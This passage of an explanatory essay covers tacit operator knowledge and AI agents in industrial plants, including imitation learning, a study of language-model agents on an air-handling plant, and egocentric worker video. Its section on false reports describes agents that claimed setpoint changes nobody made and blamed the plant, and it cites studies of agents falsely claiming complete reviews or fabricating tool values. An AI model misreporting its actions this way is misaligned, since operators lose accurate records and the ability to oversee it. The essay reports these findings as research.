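To find misleading readings, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. Fifty readings have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a million billion, which is too many to train a separate model for each. They then looked for the best subset in two ways. One was to run candidate versions, and the other, which is much safer in a plant, was to ask an expert about the situations where the candidates disagreed most.

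### When history helps

An agent can also use earlier readings. Two rounds with identical current readings may have had different readings an hour earlier. If seal pressure falls slowly before most leaks, the earlier readings contain information about whether the operator smelled a leak. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the history of each recorded run to correct for cues that only the expert saw and for disturbances that nobody saw. The method outperformed earlier ones on tasks that included simulated robot movement.

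But a history includes the operator's earlier actions, which usually predict the next one very well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a learner that repeats the previous action. Such a learner would look very accurate on a pump that almost always keeps running. de Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment in which a system given the car's past positions predicted the human driver's actions better than a system without them. When the two systems drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance of the other and had almost twice as many collisions.

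These problems remain unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls them "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Each has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert while the agent acts, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

### When correction by an expert helps

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes another error that hidden cues can cause. In its example, an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize always opens the right one. A model that learns from the expert's choices, without information about where the prize is, has to choose at random. But in its training data, the chosen box always contained the prize. If the model treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it assigns a 100% probability to winning,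 when its real chance is 50%.

In the pump example, the chance of a leak when the operator keeps the pump running is only 5 in 9,900, or 0.05%, because the operator would have stopped it on most rounds with a leak. When the agent keeps it running, the chance is still 1%, because the agent can't smell anything. An agent that treats its own decision as if an operator had made it will underestimate the danger about twentyfold, and its own record may look more reassuring the longer it runs the pump.

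Ortega and colleagues show that an agent avoids this error if it treats only the consequences of its actions, not the actions themselves, as evidence. To train such an agent, an expert who knows the hidden facts has to say what they would do in the situations the agent gets into. Recorded demonstrations, however many, are generally not enough unless developers add assumptions about what was hidden. The problem is small when the readings are detailed enough to reveal the hidden facts.

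Having an expert correct the agent as it practises on a simulator works well if the danger eventually shows in the readings. Suppose a leak doesn't affect the instruments at first but lowers the pressure after ten minutes. The operator might never have let a leak run that long, so the old log would contain no example of how to respond to the pressure drop. With correction, the agent can learn to stop the pump when the pressure drops. That is later than the operator would have stopped it, but it may be early enough.

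If the readings never change, however, the expert's corrections average out to the same 1% as before. During training on the real plant, the operator would still smell the gas and step in, so the agent and operator together would catch about 95 of the 100 leaks. Once the operator left, an agent that took the most common action would catch none. The agent could still use the smell if someone on each round entered "gas smell" or "no gas smell" before it decided, which would make the smell one of its readings.

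## Language-model agents on a working air-handling plant

To use a note such as "gas smell", a controller trained on numbers needs a new input and enough examples to learn what the note means. A language-model agent, in which a large language model reads data, calls tools and proposes or carries out actions, can read the note as written. In 2026, Joo and Kim tested whether such an agent would also take the note into account at their South Korean plant, where operators ignore the dew-point transmitter.

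### The plant and its nine tasks

The plant keeps a test chamber extremely dry. It cools incoming air, to about 8 °C according to *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (2026), and mixes it with air returning from the chamber. The mixture passes through a rotating wheel of drying material and comes out so dry that frost forms only on surfaces colder than about −40 °C. Two thirds of this air goes to the chamber. The plant heats the rest to about 130 °C and blows it back through another part of the wheel to drive the moisture out. The equipment is commercial, and several research groups use it every day.

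Joo and Kim built nine tasks from the plant's records. In five of them, the agent saw a snapshot of the plant's display and had to interpret certain values, such as a humidity reading whose label suggests the wrong location. In the other four, the agent had to diagnose real incidents. The drying unit oscillated in the first and repeatedly stopped itself in the second. In the third, low airflow set off a chain of stops, and in the fourth, a series of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server. The agent could look up past readings and the log of control actions, but nothing recorded after the moment of the task.

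Each task had a list of correct findings and a list of traps, which are plausible mistakes someone could make from the data. The main measure was how often agents avoided the most plausible mistake. This suits a study of safety judgment better than ordinary accuracy does, because it focuses on cases where someone who trusts the display will go wrong. But the traps were written by people who knew the answers, so the tasks can include only mistakes that somebody at the plant had already discovered.

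### What the agents knew about the plant

The study used four open-weight models, because plants often keep their data on their own network and need a model that runs there. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, has 9 billion parameters and the largest, GLM-5.2, about 750 billion. Joo and Kim gave them knowledge in five steps, each added to the ones before:

- controller addresses and raw numbers, without names
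- names, units and quality flags, as on the plant's display
- a text of about 45,000 characters on faulty sensors, connections between units, automatic controls, operating ranges and some lessons from past incidents
- summaries of six operating procedures
- a tool for searching the operating journal and investigation documents.

Given only raw numbers, the agents avoided the main trap in about 6% of trials. Adding names and units raised this to 60.5%, and adding the plant text raised it to 80.2%. The procedures and the search tool then barely changed overall scores, though the search tool raised trap avoidance by another 7 points.

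Joo and Kim registered this comparison in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but they revised the rules for scoring traps once. Under the original rules, the text raised avoidance from 69.8% to 84.2%, a smaller gain that supports the same conclusion.

The average hides large differences between tasks. In four tasks, the agents already avoided the trap every time with names alone, so the text could not help. In three tasks the text contained the answer, and avoidance rose by 45 to 70 points. The remaining two were diagnosis tasks whose lessons were missing from the text, and there avoidance changed by +13 and −3 points. If the nine tasks count equally, the three successful ones must have gained about 56 points on average:

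(4 × 0 + 3 × 56 + 13 − 3) / 9 ≈ 20 points.

The 20-point gain is a poor forecast for another plant, because it might have been almost zero if the text had covered none of the nine answers and would have been larger if the text had covered more of the difficult tasks. The evidence that the text helped is also weaker when the analysis allows it to help some tasks more than others. The p-value (the chance of seeing so large a gain if the text made no difference) then rises from less than one in a million to 0.025.

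On the overall score, where finding everything earns about 1, the text helped the smallest model as much as the largest. The smallest model scored 0.737 with the text, higher than the largest model's 0.672 without it. A more capable model cannot infer from general knowledge that one particular transmitter reads high.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers without being told which agent had written them. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed well with it on a sample of 121 trials (kappa 0.82). Joo compared his own verdicts with the models' on only seven trials, and the kappa of 0.696 was just below the researchers' standard of 0.7.

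### Two unscheduled stops

In one diagnosis task, the agent had to say whether the drying wheel was running and pausing on schedule. The data showed two unscheduled stops. The unit's automatic control had caused them, but an agent could easily mistake them for a fault.

An agent can work out the right answer by first checking the log of control actions, which shows no command before either stop. This rules out an operator as the cause and leaves a fault or the automatic control. The agent then needs to know that this unit sometimes stops itself, which is obvious to the people who run it but easy to miss from the readings alone.

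In one trial with only names and units, GLM-5.2 found both stops, checked the log and avoided the trap, but it also invented a meaning for a status code. With the plant text, it recognised the self-stopping cycle after three tool calls but did not mention the missing commands. It avoided the trap in three of five attempts with only names and units, and in four of five with the plant text.

Joo and Kim also tried a version in which agents could query a structured description of the plant item by item. GLM-5.2's fifth query returned an account of the unit's automatic states, which explained the stops. EXAONE-4.5-33B, a mid-sized model, found the same account but never checked the log. Qwen3.5-9B twice asked for an item that did not exist, then gave no answer.

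The invented status code is worrying even though the diagnosis was right. According to the plant text, a flag showing normal operation can hide an abnormal cycle of the drying unit. Operators learned this from an incident, and an agent that guesses what a code means could lead them to repeat the mistake. Dismissing a real fault as automatic behaviour could be dangerous, whereas mistaking an automatic stop for a fault wastes an inspection.

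### Lessons left in the journal

Because the agents neglected the search tool, it was unclear whether they could not use the lessons or did not look for them. To find out, Joo and Kim supplied the lesson from each incident in three ways: as part of the plant text, as the original journal entry in the prompt, or only in the searchable journal.

| Where the lesson was | Oscillating drying unit | Chain of stops at low airflow | Self-stopping drying unit | Setpoint changes from outside |
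|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant text | 0.885 | 1.019 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Journal entry in the prompt | 0.922 | 1.023 | 0.571 | 0.550 |
| Searchable journal only | 0.642 | 0.856 | 0.291 | 0.396 |

These are overall scores, which can slightly exceed 1 because of a bonus point. In all four tasks, the agents did worst when they had to look for the lesson themselves. In the first two tasks, they used the search tool in 4 of 24 trials and found the decisive sentence in three of those, all with GLM-5.2.

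In those two tasks, every agent avoided the main trap even without the lesson, but they lost points on other things the lesson contained. The remedy for the oscillation was to switch the drying unit from automatic to manual. Agents with the lesson in the plant text earned full marks for this, while those that had to search earned 41%. The agents that had to search earned 33% for the trigger of the chain of stops, a humidity reading stuck at 0%. An agent can therefore pass a test based on the main trap without knowing what to do about the problem.

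Nobody at the plant had turned the journal entries for the last two incidents into lessons, so a separate language model did this for the experiment. Scores rose by 0.20 and 0.08 compared with the searchable journal, though one of the four models did worse and the average gain is uncertain. If the result holds up, a language model could help keep a plant's documents current, as long as an operator has first written the incident down.

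Placing the whole journal in the prompt is not an easy solution, because the journal and related documents are about 33 times as long as the plant text and grow every year. In the experiment, the researchers selected the right entry in advance, but during a new incident nobody knows yet which entry that is. Joo and Kim therefore recommend adding each lesson to the plant text soon after the incident, so that an agent does not have to decide to search for it.

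Better models may reduce the problem. When the plant's description was available only through queries, GLM-5.2 queried it in all 27 trials and scored 0.911, about the same as when it was given the text. EXAONE-4.5-33B queried it in two trials and scored about as well as it did with no description.

But the strongest models also leave records unread. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of documents or code small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 41. These agents were explicitly told to review the files, whereas Joo and Kim's agents could choose whether to search the journal.

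### Information in the prompt that models overrule

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a plant only has to put the right information in the prompt, as Joo and Kim's results might suggest. Donghwan Kim, an independent researcher, tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on faults in a simulated chemical plant. Each model first diagnosed the fault from a summary of the readings. It then answered again with one sentence added to the prompt, stating the diagnosis made by a small statistical program trained on such faults.

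| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models given the program's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Program alone | 83.3% |
| Best possible choice between the two in every case | 92.8% |

The extra sentence helped, but the models would have done better if they had always copied it. When the program was right and the model was wrong, the model failed to correct itself in 140 of 295 cases. The model less often made the opposite error, adopting the program's wrong answer in 15 of the 99 cases where its own was right.

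The prompt included a statement that the program's diagnosis was not physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it. A diagnosis alone also gives less reason for belief than an explanation of why a sensor reads high. Still, an operator's report of a gas smell would reach an agent in much the same way, as one sentence next to a page of normal readings. Before relying on an agent to act on such a report, a plant should test whether it does.

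### Fourteen runs on the live plant

Few researchers have let language models change settings on real equipment. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning published up to March 2026. Four had reached a pilot, and none reported sustained use. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They also ask companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

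In Joo and Kim's live runs, every command had to pass through a safety layer, fixed software that refuses commands outside set limits. It checked whether the agent was allowed to change the setpoint, whether the new value was within range, and whether a person had recently changed anything on the plant. It also limited the size and frequency of changes. If a command passed, the layer wrote the new value, read it back and logged the result.

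In eight runs, the agents had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly less dry by raising its dew point into a band between −24 and −21 °C. In six runs, they had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. GLM-5.2 did most of the runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of the dew-point runs.

All eight dew-point runs reached the band within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. The other two started with the chamber unusually warm after daytime experiments, so it is unclear whether the agents could have reached the target. The agents can clearly make simple adjustments, but each run required them only to move one setpoint in the right direction, and none included a dangerous fault.

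The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. These refusals are little cause for alarm, because the agents had no advance information about which setpoint they could change or by how much, and had to learn this from the refusals. Fifteen refusals were for the wrong setpoint. In 11 of these, the agent tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's documents advise adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. Nine refusals were for exceeding the limit on total change, and one was for too large a step.

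A count of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an agent's judgment is. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports a similar problem with a simulated column, where a safety gate intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the operating target itself lay on a safety limit.

### Reports of changes that never happened

The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported what they had done. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes that nobody had made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. It twice noticed that the setpoint had not changed, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

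Joo and Kim had language models check each of an agent's factual claims against the prompt and the tool results from the same turn. Depending on the run, 24 to 68% of GLM-5.2's claims had no support in either. The range was 4 to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data on every turn. In two of GLM-5.2's runs, the researchers put current readings in every prompt and asked again whenever the agent answered without calling a tool. In those runs, 31 to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59% in similar runs without these measures.

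Frontier models make related errors on other tasks. In 80% of the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, the agent either claimed the review was complete or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Clear error messages are a simple way to prevent some false reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed without returning an error, agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases. When the tool returned an explicit error, they reported the failure honestly. But error messages cannot help when the agent never sends a command, as happened in the three-hour run.

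False reports could also spoil the plant's written knowledge. If operators had let the agent write the journal for that run, it would contain five changes that never took place and the agent's theory that the plant had failed to respond. Someone might later turn that entry into a lesson. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, not the agent's own account, should be the record of what an agent did.

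### A coating run with nothing to coat

A safety layer contains only limits that somebody thought to write down and that the equipment can check. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) found several problems that a safety layer did not catch. They asked an agent to write programs for a machine that makes X-ray mirrors by depositing very thin layers of ruthenium and carbon on glass. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the programs for all the mirrors the team scored. Each mirror needed 30 pairs of layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick.

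The agent worked from deposition rates that another AI session had derived from the laboratory's archive. The first two mirrors came out about 20% too thick because the machine was now depositing carbon about 30% faster than the archive indicated. The safety layer did not stop the program because it was valid.

After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected its programs with the rule

thickness = *r* × (*t* − *t*₀),

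where *r* is the deposition rate, *t* the exposure time and *t*₀ a short delay before the layer starts to grow. For carbon, it estimated a rate of 0.05516 nanometres per second and a delay of 6.07 seconds, and cut the exposure from about 133 to 103.55 seconds. This gives 0.05516 × (103.55 − 6.07) ≈ 5.38 nanometres, the intended thickness of the carbon layer. The next mirror was 2.26% off target and the one after that 0.79%.

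An outdated record did little lasting harm, because the team could measure each mirror and try again. But the researchers had to amend the instructions seven times, and three of the amendments added knowledge missing from the calibration record. One required the agent to check that the electrical discharges had started before any material reached the glass.

Once, the operator forgot to put the glass in the machine. The agent ran the whole program on an empty holder, and the run finished normally. The machine had no sensor for the glass, so neither the agent nor the safety layer could detect the mistake, though anyone who looked at the holder would have seen it. The team found out from a routine check later that day. Without a sensor, neither more careful reasoning about the available data nor another rule in the safety layer would have helped.

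Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, and nobody deliberately tried to break its safety layer. The paper does list 16 defects that the work exposed, most of them in the software and its records.

### Leaving retrieval to fixed software

Joo and Kim let the agent decide whether to look for information. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their controls, removed that choice from an assistant now in use at two gas power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes how the assistant helps engineers find out why a turbine shut itself down. The controller of one turbine contains about 28,000 logic blocks, and tracing a shutdown back through them can take a senior engineer hours.

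The team's first attempt used an AI model to read a 6,979-page printout of the control logic. Only about half the connections it extracted were correct. Controls engineers then told the team that the software used to write the logic could export it directly. A laptop could load the export in under ten seconds. The engineers normally exchanged the printout, so nobody had mentioned the export. This is the simplest kind of relational tacit knowledge, and one conversation was enough to transfer it.

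The next version was an agent that chose its own search tools. It answered some questions without searching and made as many as 31 searches for others. The team replaced it with a fixed procedure. The software first assigns the question to one of eight types, using the language model if the wording is unclear, or declines to answer. Fixed code then finds the named components and retrieves the relevant logic, and the language model explains the result.

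The fixed procedure and the agent used the same language model and answered the same 40 test questions, each asked three times. The fixed procedure scored 94% for correctness and the agent 85%. The fixed procedure also retrieved the same evidence every time. The agent sometimes skipped the search, which matters more than the exact scores because another language model graded the answers and all the questions concerned the logic around one alarm.

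Fu and Gabriel tested the assistant on a real shutdown from October 2025. It showed that the alarm came on when

(A or D) and not B and C,

where A means that a valve is not in its commanded position, D keeps the alarm on once it has started, and B and C are other conditions in the turbine. A separate program then checked the stored measurements. The command to the valve had fallen from 100 to 40, but its measured position had stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved. The two programs together explained the shutdown, but an engineer still had to find out why the valve was stuck.

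The assistant can read plant data but cannot change anything. Fu and Gabriel could not measure whether the assistant saves engineers time or prevents mistakes, because the plants do not send usage data to the company.

Fixed retrieval works well for control logic because every signal has an exact name and eight types of search cover the supported questions. Journal entries are harder to search because one operator may have written "unit hunting again" about the same oscillation that a colleague described in technical terms. A plant could still require its software to search the journal before every diagnosis so that the agent can't skip it, but the search could return the wrong entry.

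### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Joo and Kim's study is good evidence that agents can fail to use lessons already in a plant's files, but much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. None of its tasks depended on a smell, a sound or the feel of a machine. The researchers needed to know what had happened to score an answer, so every task concerned something that operators had recognised, investigated and recorded.

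The two tasks in which avoidance changed by +13 and −3 points come closest to showing how agents perform when nobody has written the lessons down. Their lessons were in the journal but not in the plant text, and the agents hardly ever searched the journal. The rest of the plant text did little to make up for the missing lessons. This suggests that agents will not reliably work out missing lessons from general engineering knowledge, but the result comes from two incidents at one plant, with models weaker than the best now available.

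Stronger agents can learn a great deal that nobody has told them when the data contain it. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents two hours to build programs that diagnose faults or predict wear, then tested most of the programs on machines the agents had not seen. The tests used 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries and wind turbines. The score for each test was

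*S* = 100 × max(0, 1 − *E*/*B*),

where *E* is the program's error and *B* is the average error of two simple standard models. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 43, which means it removed a little under half of the standard models' error. The researchers also reproduced published methods on four of the datasets, and only 6 of 30 versions beat Astra's own design.

Astra's advantage came mostly from studying the data. Its plans were worth only about 1.5 points more than a weaker agent's when both had to plan from a description of the task alone, but 6 to 13 points more when both could examine the data first. Giving the agents collections of expert knowledge did not appear to help.

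This result differs from that of Joo and Kim, whose agents benefited greatly from written knowledge, because the agents in the two studies had different data to learn from. Chen and colleagues supplied many examples with correct answers, while Joo and Kim's agents had the history of one plant and nobody to tell them which readings were misleading. Some of the public datasets also come from laboratories that deliberately ran bearings until they failed. In a plant, a mechanic who hears a bearing going bad replaces it, so the data end before a failure that an agent could learn from.

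## Interviewing and filming workers to record more of their skill

A mechanic who replaces a noisy bearing could also describe the noise or wear a camera during the repair. Some companies now build assistants that question operators during a shift, and others film tasks from the worker's point of view to train robots.

### An assistant that asks how a fault was fixed

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of trials at two European detergent factories. The production lines switched between more than a hundred products, and each line usually had two operators. Managers had noticed that some shifts did much better than others and wanted operators to share what they knew.

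The assistant collected knowledge through conversation, filling in a form with the symptom, the affected part, the type and location of the problem, the task under way, the solution and the root cause. In the first trial, in 2021, a researcher played the assistant over a headset. If an operator said "it", the researcher asked which part they meant. Factory noise interfered with speech, so the next version used text and offered buttons with likely answers taken from the machine's data.

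In the final version, operators typed a report and could answer a series of "why" questions to find the root cause. GPT-3.5, an early language model, checked the reasoning and compared it with existing entries. After an authorised employee approved the report, colleagues could find it by asking the assistant a question.

A form like this works well for tricks such as one operator's method of freeing a stuck canister by pouring water over it, but less well for machine tuning. Operators adjusted the line's speed to the product and the conditions, and some doubted that others could copy their methods. The researchers therefore concentrated on fixing faults, where everyone saw the benefit. This made the assistant more useful, but it also meant that the trials mostly left out the knowledge that was hardest to put into words.

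The study's evidence is 251 comments about the assistant from 40 operators, managers and technicians, most of whom tried a version of it for half an hour or less. Many liked it, and one said the factory lost a few hours every week on faults that somebody had already solved. The comments don't show how much of the operators' knowledge the assistant captured.

One way to estimate that is to interview the same crew twice, with different interviewers. Suppose the first interview produces 20 warning signs, the second produces 15, and 10 appear in both. If the interviews are independent, the estimated total is

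20 × 15 / 10 = 30,

so the 25 different signs found so far are about 83% of it. But signs that operators cannot describe will appear in neither interview. The method therefore underestimates the total most where the crew relies most on tacit knowledge.

### Why operators leave things out

Managers at the detergent factories wanted detailed entries, while operators wanted to type as little as possible. One operator thought an error code and a description would be enough, although another pointed out that some faults have no code. Operators also had little reason to expect their effort to be worthwhile. The existing reporting system was unreliable, and one operator said the standard instructions dated from 2003 or 2004.

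Some experienced operators were proud of their own methods and saw no need to exchange them. Managers said some hid what they knew to keep their influence. One operator accused of this blamed a misunderstanding about what the problem was.

Many also worried about surveillance. One version of the assistant used cameras that reduced people to anonymous stick figures to detect which machine an operator was standing near. The workers' council approved the cameras, but somebody put a sticker over one. The researchers took this as a refusal and switched the tracking off.

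Operators may also deliberately leave things out of what they record. Kernan Freire and colleagues cite one study in which operators entered incomplete data on purpose so that managers would not have complete information. In another, operators asked to write training material left out their valuable informal knowledge and described the standard procedure instead. For an agent learning from it, such material would only repeat the official procedure, without showing where the crew departs from it.

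Some departures from procedure are dangerous. At one of the detergent factories, an operator said that people often turned over the cards for small maintenance jobs without doing the work. Anyone who admits this to a recording assistant gives managers evidence against the crew. The researchers kept entries anonymous. This makes honesty safer but prevents readers from judging an entry by its author's experience.

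### Notes attached to vibration signals

Maintenance analysts already write notes as part of their work, so collecting them takes little extra effort. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* describes this practice in the process industry. Sensors record the vibration of rotating machinery, and software raises an alarm when a signal looks abnormal. An analyst then examines the signal and attaches a note or a work order if a fault has developed significantly.

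A note stored with the signal can preserve some tacit knowledge because the analyst doesn't have to describe the pattern that caused concern.

With the help of one experienced analyst, the developers tested the language-model agents that look up such notes, and they report that the agents gave meaningful support in handling alarms. The test did not measure how much of the analysts' skill the notes contain. Analysts find fewer than 20% of alarms informative. If they write notes mainly about real faults, the notes will seldom include their reasons for dismissing the other alarms, which an agent needs to learn when it can safely dismiss one.

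### Cameras on workers' heads

Filming doesn't require workers to explain anything. In November 2025, the American start-up Build AI released *Egocentric-10K*, a dataset of 10,000 hours of first-person ("egocentric") video from 2,138 workers in 85 factories. Head-mounted cameras recorded the video in high definition, without sound. The accompanying data identify each factory and worker by number but don't include the worker's task or experience.

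Build AI released *Egocentric-100K* a month later, with 100,405 hours of video from 14,228 workers. Its frames have about an eighteenth as many pixels, which may be enough to follow a hand but not to read a small gauge. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, says Build AI released about a million hours in April 2026.

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more varied collection by another American company, Hub Labs. The first release has 10,124 hours of recordings from 12,227 people who wore phones on their heads while doing jobs such as bricklaying, wiring and engine repair. Contributors agreed to let companies train AI on their recordings, and Hub Labs paid them an undisclosed amount.

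Build AI's descriptions of its two datasets mention neither consent nor pay. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* investigated later filming, in April 2026, at a garment factory in Gurugram. Workers there earned 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month for 12-hour shifts. They said nobody had obtained their consent, and that the people who handed out the cameras wanted to find out how workers spent their shifts. A manager at Egolab, which Build AI had bought in March, said the company had obtained consent "in our own way".

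NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman in Karur who earns $90 a month packing textiles. She was wearing a camera for the third time when a reporter told her the footage would train robots. Some other workers sign up to be filmed because they are paid by the hour for it.

Poor treatment of workers can also spoil the data. Egolab offered factory owners a report on labour efficiency in return for access. A sample report put workers' idle time at 2.2 hours a day, including conversations with colleagues. Crews warn and teach one another by talking, so a worker who knows about such reports has a reason to stop talking on camera. Some workers in Gurugram switched their cameras off. They later realised the footage might help make them redundant, although most doubted a robot could sew a coat properly.

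### Fifteen minutes at a watchmaker's bench

One HubEgo episode shows a watchmaker testing and assembling a watch movement for 14.8 minutes. The watchmaker fits and oils the wheels, installs the winding stem, date ring and springs, and tightens the screws. At least one hand is visible in 99.8% of the sampled frames.

| What the watchmaker may rely on | What the recording contains |
|---|---|
| Hand movements | Nearly all of them, from one angle |
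| Order of the steps | Visible in the video, with a machine-written summary |
| Where to look | The direction of the head, but not of the eyes |
| How hard to turn a screw | No measurement of force |
| The click of a part settling into place | No sound, because Hub Labs removed it |
| Heat or smell | Nothing |
| A reason to reject a part or wait | At most a visible pause or a discarded part |
| What to do in a rare emergency | Nothing, unless one happened during filming |

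Better equipment could fill some of these gaps, as several research datasets include sound and eye tracking. But the way companies edit video creates another gap. Amirian and colleagues kept only the parts in which a person's hands were doing the named task, and cut every long stretch without hands. They also removed detected faces, documents and screens for privacy.

This editing makes sense for training robots. In one cited experiment, adding unedited first-person video to the training data made a robot perform slightly worse than it did with robot data alone. Adding video with a steady camera and visible hands made it perform slightly better.

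The deleted parts may be the most valuable for safety judgment, though. An operator who steps back after smelling gas, listens to a pump or checks a control screen is no longer doing the named task, so the edited video would leave out many of the moments when operators decided to stop work.

### What robots learn from the footage

First-person video has made robots more dexterous. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of it, then gave the model a few demonstrations on a robot with human-like hands. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate a playing card from a deck, use tongs, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. Pretraining on the video improved average task completion by over 55% compared with a model trained without it.

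They also measured the model's error in predicting human hand movements. It closely followed

error = *a* − *b* ln(*D*),

where *D* is the number of hours of video and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling therefore reduces the error by the same amount, *b* ln 2. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much extra video.

*Motus2* (2026) tested five tasks that need skilled fingers, with 20 attempts at each. The robot never succeeded when trained without first-person video. Adding the video raised the average success rate to 51%, and further training to bring the model closer to the robot's own situation raised it to 84%. For screwing in a light bulb, the three rates were 0%, 55% and 90%. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), performance on four real tasks kept improving as human video increased to 7,831 hours, the most the team tried,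 with no increase in robot data.

It is harder to tell what factory footage contributes. The training data for *RxBrain* (2026), a model for robots, mixes Egocentric-10K with many other sources.

### Whether more hours and more sensors would be enough

Optimists can point out that a robot doesn't need a record of everything the worker felt, because it can learn the movements from people and then learn how hard to grip by practising with its own hands. Some skills may also appear only with very large amounts of training data, so failure with less data doesn't prove that video can't teach them. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue reports that a robot from the company Dyna Robotics never turned a lockbox key after training on up to 100,000 hours of human video, but succeeded 90% of the time after training on a million hours.

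Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, give a reason for doubt. They trained models to predict the next frames of a first-person video from the person's movements. To score a prediction, they compared the area *A* that a hand or object occupied in the predicted frame with its real area *B*:

score = area of overlap between *A* and *B* / total area covered by *A* or *B*.

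With more video, the models became good at predicting hands but remained much worse at predicting the objects the hands were moving. In one example, the predicted hands were almost exactly right, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. Increasing the video from 300 to 30,000 hours raised one model's object score by only 0.14. A training method that concentrated on the objects helped but left a large gap. This matters for safety because an agent has to predict what its action will do to the equipment.

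More varied training video can also make a robot worse at some tasks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ego4WAM*, found that human demonstrations with unfamiliar objects raised a robot's success with those objects from 10% to 60%. But when they expanded the training video from 500 common tasks to 6,000, including many rare ones, the robot's scores on precision tasks fell.

Scale and robot practice will probably recover much of the somatic skill in common manual tasks. The results so far include delicate work that many people would have expected to require recordings of touch. The case is much weaker for recognising danger, because none of these experiments tested it and the relevant events are rare.

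Suppose a particular kind of dangerous leak occurs once in every 100,000 hours of work, or about once in 50 working years. The chance that a dataset contains no example is

10,000 hours: e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

100,000 hours: e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

A million hours would contain about ten examples on average, spread over different factories and machines. Editing would remove some of them if the workers stopped work and walked away. Extra sensors would help only if they were running at those moments and measured what the workers noticed.

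Unlike a company filming to train robots, a plant that wants to record safety judgment should keep the sound, the screens and the moments when nobody touches anything. It could also show operators the footage soon afterwards and ask why they paused, much as interviewers using the Critical Decision Method take experts back through an incident. *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of 197 hours of first-person industrial video, includes pairs of people working as teacher and student. Filming such pairs with sound can also capture reasons, because a teacher has to explain things that an experienced worker alone would leave unsaid.

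## A statistical test for knowledge missing from the data

Interviews and cameras add to a plant's records, but neither shows whether something important is still missing. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpertTest, which tests for such gaps even if nobody can say what is missing. For each past case, it needs the recorded features *X*, the expert's prediction *Ŷ*, and the actual outcome *Y*.

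If experts know nothing useful beyond *X*, they cannot tell apart two cases with the same features. Their predictions may still differ, because of a guess or a bad mood, but the differences will have nothing to do with the outcomes. Prediction and outcome are then independent once *X* is fixed:

P(Y, Ŷ | X) = P(Y | X) × P(Ŷ | X).

ExpertTest tests for evidence against this equation. If the expert's predictions are still associated with outcomes among cases that share the same features, the expert must be using information that no algorithm could get from *X*, such as the smell in the leaking pump example.

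### Swapping the experts' predictions

The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose features are identical, or as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and work out how often a swapped dataset has fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random.

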